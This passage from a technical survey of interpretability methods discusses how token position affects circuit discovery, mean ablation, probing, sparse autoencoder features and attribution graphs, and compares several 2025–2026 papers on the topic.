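The main measure, hard faithfulness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit predicts the same next token as the full model. Soft faithfulness divides the circuit's value of $M$ by the full model's. Haklay and colleagues present the results as curves over a wide range of circuit sizes:

| Task and model | Approximate sizes, in edges | Positional compared with non-positional circuits |
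|---|---|---|
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 32 to 131,000 | similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 32 to 131,000 | high faithfulness at much smaller sizes |
| Indirect object, Llama-3-8B | 2,000 to 8.4 million | high faithfulness at much smaller sizes |
| Pronouns, Llama-3-8B | 2,000 to 8.4 million | high faithfulness at much smaller sizes |

A non-positional circuit must include an edge at every token position, even if the model uses it at only one. In a 15-token prompt, that can mean 15 edges instead of one, which partly explains why non-positional circuits are larger than positional ones.

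Automatic schemas made with the mask produced circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas. On the year task, both kinds of schema split the starting year into its first two and last two digits. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span, and small circuits were less faithful. In Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better on the indirect-object task than the human schema, which researchers had designed for GPT-2 small.

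In the pronoun task, faithfulness depended on circuit size. Small circuits often gave the correct answer when the full model gave the stereotyped one, but the stereotyped answer returned as the circuits grew. Examining only one small circuit could therefore have made the model seem less prone to stereotyped answers than it was. Haklay and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that some components support both answers.

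All prompts that share a schema must have their spans in the same order, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyse "Mary and John …, John" separately from "John and Mary …, John". Putting both names in one span would let the prompts share a schema but would mix the effects of the two names. This is a serious limit for the indirect-object task, because the position signal changes when the names swap order. The method can find a circuit for each order, but comparing the circuits requires another experiment.

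### Averaging over different roles

Ablating a component by replacing its output with an average over many prompts can mislead if the prompts have different layouts, because the average at a given position then combines outputs for tokens with different roles. The fourth token is "John" in "When Mary and John went" but "and" in "Then, Mary and John went". Averaging the component's outputs at that position can give later components a vector that fits neither prompt.

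Even when prompts have matching roles, a head's average output can mislead if one name order is more common. Suppose a head outputs +1 when the repeated name comes first and −1 when it comes second. If 80 of 100 prompts have the repeated name first, the average is 0.6. Replacing the head's output with this average preserves most of the position signal on those 80 prompts, so the head seems less important than it is. A balanced set gives an average of 0, which removes the signal.

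In mean ablation, researchers replace a head's output with an average taken either at each position or over all positions, depending on what they want to remove. If the output contains a token part and a position part, averaging at each position removes differences between tokens but keeps the position part, while averaging over all positions removes differences in both. Running both ablations shows how much of the head's effect depends on position. As further controls, researchers can average by role, use equal numbers of prompts for each order, or insert the head's output from a single prompt with the same layout.

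Averaging edge scores over a dataset can also mix scores from different list positions. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied prompts that say which object is in which box and then ask about one box. They found a separate circuit for each list position in Qwen2.5-7B, using 5% of the model's edges. They measured faithfulness on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with every component ablated scores 0. The circuit for the first position scored 0.93 on questions about that position but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

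Neighbouring positions had similar circuits. The number of edges they shared, divided by the number in either circuit, was between 0.60 and 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. Changing the position also changes the distance from the question, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two causes the difference. Either way, a circuit found at one position may not work at another.

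The proposed remedy is to group prompts with similar edge scores before looking for circuits. The researchers use the groups to form hypotheses about which prompts use different mechanisms, then test each circuit on the other groups. Grouping can separate prompts about early list items from prompts about late ones, but it doesn't separate the tokens within a prompt.

### Templates that let position stand in for meaning

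A probe may seem to detect a token's meaning when it has learned only where the token stands. Suppose every training sentence has the form "John gave Mary tea", and a probe has to identify the giver. It can succeed by choosing the first token or the first name. Exchanging the two names doesn't help, because the giver still comes first. The table shows which strategies work when the layout changes:

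| Test sentence | Choose the first token | Choose the first name | Identify the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| John gave Mary tea | right | right | right |
| Yesterday John gave Mary tea | wrong | right | right |
| Mary got tea from John | wrong | wrong | right |

Adding a prefix changes only the index of each name, while rewording the sentence changes the order of the names and keeps the meaning. After rewording, a probe that relies on order would give consistently wrong answers rather than random ones. Adding filler between the names can test whether the probe depends on the distance between them.

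Ignoring position can also lead researchers to misread patching results. If both prompts share a template, replacing a vector at the second name may transfer the name's place in the order rather than the person's identity. Wang and colleagues distinguished the two by using random names, swapping their order, and lengthening the opening. If a patch still works when the opening's length changes, its effect can't depend only on absolute index, and if it still picks out the same person after the names are swapped, it is unlikely to depend only on order.

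Aligned prompts are still useful for the patching itself. *Beyond Patching* recommends that the original and altered prompts have the same length and division into tokens and differ only in the feature under study, because unrelated differences also affect the score. Researchers can keep each pair aligned while varying the layout between pairs.

### Reading a head from token pairs

A table of scores for every pair of tokens fully describes a first-layer head's attention only if that attention depends on token identity alone. Researchers who use such a table for a positional head can mistake common word pairs, such as "of the" and "in the" in the mean-field example, for the head's function.

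With rotary encoding, a table calculated at one distance can rank tokens incorrectly at another. In the earlier example with a single rotating pair, token A scored higher than token B at distance 0 but lower at distance 2. A researcher who calculated only the unrotated scores would conclude that the head always prefers A.

Feature tables replace tokens with features from a sparse autoencoder. The forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* uses them to examine where heads attend and what they copy in the middle layers of Gemma 2. Features can describe context that tokens alone leave out. But Gemma 2 uses rotary position encoding, so a complete table needs a score for each pair of features at each distance.

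The simplest control is to run the head on random tokens. If it still attends to the previous token, its pattern doesn't depend on familiar word pairs. Researchers can also swap tokens, as Urrutia and colleagues did, and calculate the same table at several distances. If a head combines content with position, its attention pattern will change in both tests.

### Position in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder usually processes the vector $x$ at each token separately. In a common design, it calculates the features and reconstructs the vector as follows:

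$$f_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x+b_k), \qquad \hat{x} = c+\sum_k f_k d_k$$

A sparse autoencoder receives one token's activation vector $x$, without the token's index or the vectors of other tokens, so its features can depend on position only if $x$ already contains information about it. In GPT-2, the vector entering the first layer includes a position vector, which an accurate reconstruction must also include. A rotary model adds no position vector to that input, so features in later layers can reflect position only if attention has already written it into the residual stream.

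GPT-2's position vectors form a helix, and a position feature would be active along part of it. Suppose the feature ignores distance along the helix's axis and is active at position $i$ when $\cos(i\omega-\varphi)$ is above 0.5. It would then be active for one third of a turn, or about 167 tokens if a full turn takes 500. It would become active again in the next turn unless it also used distance along the axis. Covering the whole text would require several such features with different angles $\varphi$.

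A researcher who reads the texts that most activate a feature for early positions might label it "introductions" or "headlines", since these are common at the start of documents. The researcher can test the label by plotting the feature's activation against position on random tokens, or by adding a prefix to move the same passage to later positions. If the activation follows position, the label is wrong.

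Features can also represent a word's position relative to other words. One example is the GPT-2 feature for a repeated name whose earlier copy followed "and". Adding a prefix to the prompt should not remove this feature. Summing its activity over the whole prompt would show that it was active, but not at which name.

Some earlier work on circuits of sparse features kept token positions separate. Haklay and colleagues note that one such method used prompts from fully aligned templates and that another was evaluated on only a few examples. Even with separate features, researchers still need to align positions when they combine results across prompts.

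### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph traces how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method with an 18-layer model. The method replaces the model's feed-forward networks with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate how a network transforms its input. Each feature in the graph belongs to a particular layer and token position, so the graph distinguishes between positions.

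The graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one token over another. To make effects add up, the method keeps the attention weights fixed at their values on the prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting effect of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ the strength of the path between them. A small change in a head's output really has two parts:

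$$dy_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,dv_j + \sum_j da_{ij}\,v_j$$

The first sum covers changes in what the head copies. The second covers changes in where it attends, and holding attention fixed removes it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) also notes that earlier components influence a feature through both routes, but its formula for attention includes only the copied values.

In the earlier induction example, "A B C D A" with a start marker, the induction head gave B a weight of 0.99 because B's vector contained a record of the preceding A. Without that record, all six tokens would have equal scores and B's weight would fall to 0.17. A graph with fixed attention keeps the weight at 0.99 even then, so it shows that the induction head copied B but omits the previous-token head's role in directing attention there.

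Researchers still use fixed attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) holds attention fixed when it calculates its graphs, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) holds the model's nonlinear operations fixed. Both then keep the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final logit and the edges that account for 95% of the remaining edge effect. These percentages cover only effects that the graph can represent, so they don't mean that the graph explains 80% of the reasons for the prediction.

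### Explaining where a head attends

The missing part can be calculated from pairs of features. Suppose the vector at the query token is a sum of features $f_a$ with directions $d_a$, and the key token's vector is a sum of features $f_b$ with directions $d_b$. Leaving out normalisation and reconstruction errors, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a\sum_b f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\,d_aM_{i-j}d_b^\top$$

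In a model with rotary encoding, the matrix $M_{i-j}$ includes the rotation for the distance between the tokens. In a model with added position vectors, $M$ is the same at every distance, and position enters through the features. For an induction head, a large term in the attention score could pair "the current token is A" with "the previous token was A". For a previous-token head in a rotary model, the same features would give a high score only at distance 1, so listing the features without the distance would not explain why the head attends to the previous token.

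*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the few directions in the vectors that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space of queries and keys into interpretable parts, then calculates how much each part contributes to an attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained. The unexplained amount is useful because a plausible pair of features may account for only a small part of the score. The paper applies this method to heads that select items by category and to the binding features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues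 studied.

A high score doesn't guarantee high attention, because the softmax normalizes scores across all the available tokens. To explain why a head attended to token B and not token C, researchers need the difference between their scores. They can then patch or remove the features behind that difference and check whether attention changes.

### Whether recent circuit methods separate positions

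Four circuit-discovery papers from 2026 mostly define circuits by components without separating token positions. Rai, Geva and Yao treat each attention head or feed-forward network as a single component and average edge scores over prompts. *Beyond Patching* also counts edges between components. It scores a whole component by adding the absolute values of its edge scores, which stops positive and negative scores from cancelling but doesn't separate positions.

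Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) state in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that their circuits consist of edges between components and that they didn't test for differences between token positions. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) rank attention heads with a method that addresses a different problem, the effect of backup heads. In the indirect-object circuit, ordinary patching gave the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the main ones 0.14, while the new method gave the backups 0.60 and the main ones 1.16. Accounting better for interactions between heads can therefore correct a ranking without showing at which tokens the heads matter.

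These papers are not a complete survey, but they show that the position-aware approach has not become standard. Attribution graphs do keep token positions separate, but a typical graph covers a single prompt, so positions don't need to be matched across prompts.

### When ignoring position is reasonable

A non-positional circuit is simpler, and it can describe a head that does the same thing at every position. An induction head, for example, can use the same weights to continue a repeated pattern at the 20th token or the 500th. Listing its edges separately at each position would make the circuit much longer and could hide that they all perform the same operation.

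Pooling scores across tokens also helps when prompts have no shared structure. A collection of ordinary web pages has no obvious "second name" or "final verb" to align, and forcing a schema onto it could create distinctions that the model doesn't use. Pooling also gives each edge more data, which can make a small, recurring effect easier to detect. Adding absolute scores avoids cancellation, but many small effects can still outrank a large one.

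Differences between positional circuits can also be misleading. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens grouped by their frequency in the training data. The circuits had different edges but worked across all frequency groups. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The extraction method had often selected different edges for the same computation.

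The same could happen when researchers compare circuits for different positions. They can test this by running each position's circuit at the other positions and repeating the search on new prompts. The test should keep only the edges the search selected. In the copying experiments, keeping all outgoing edges of the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
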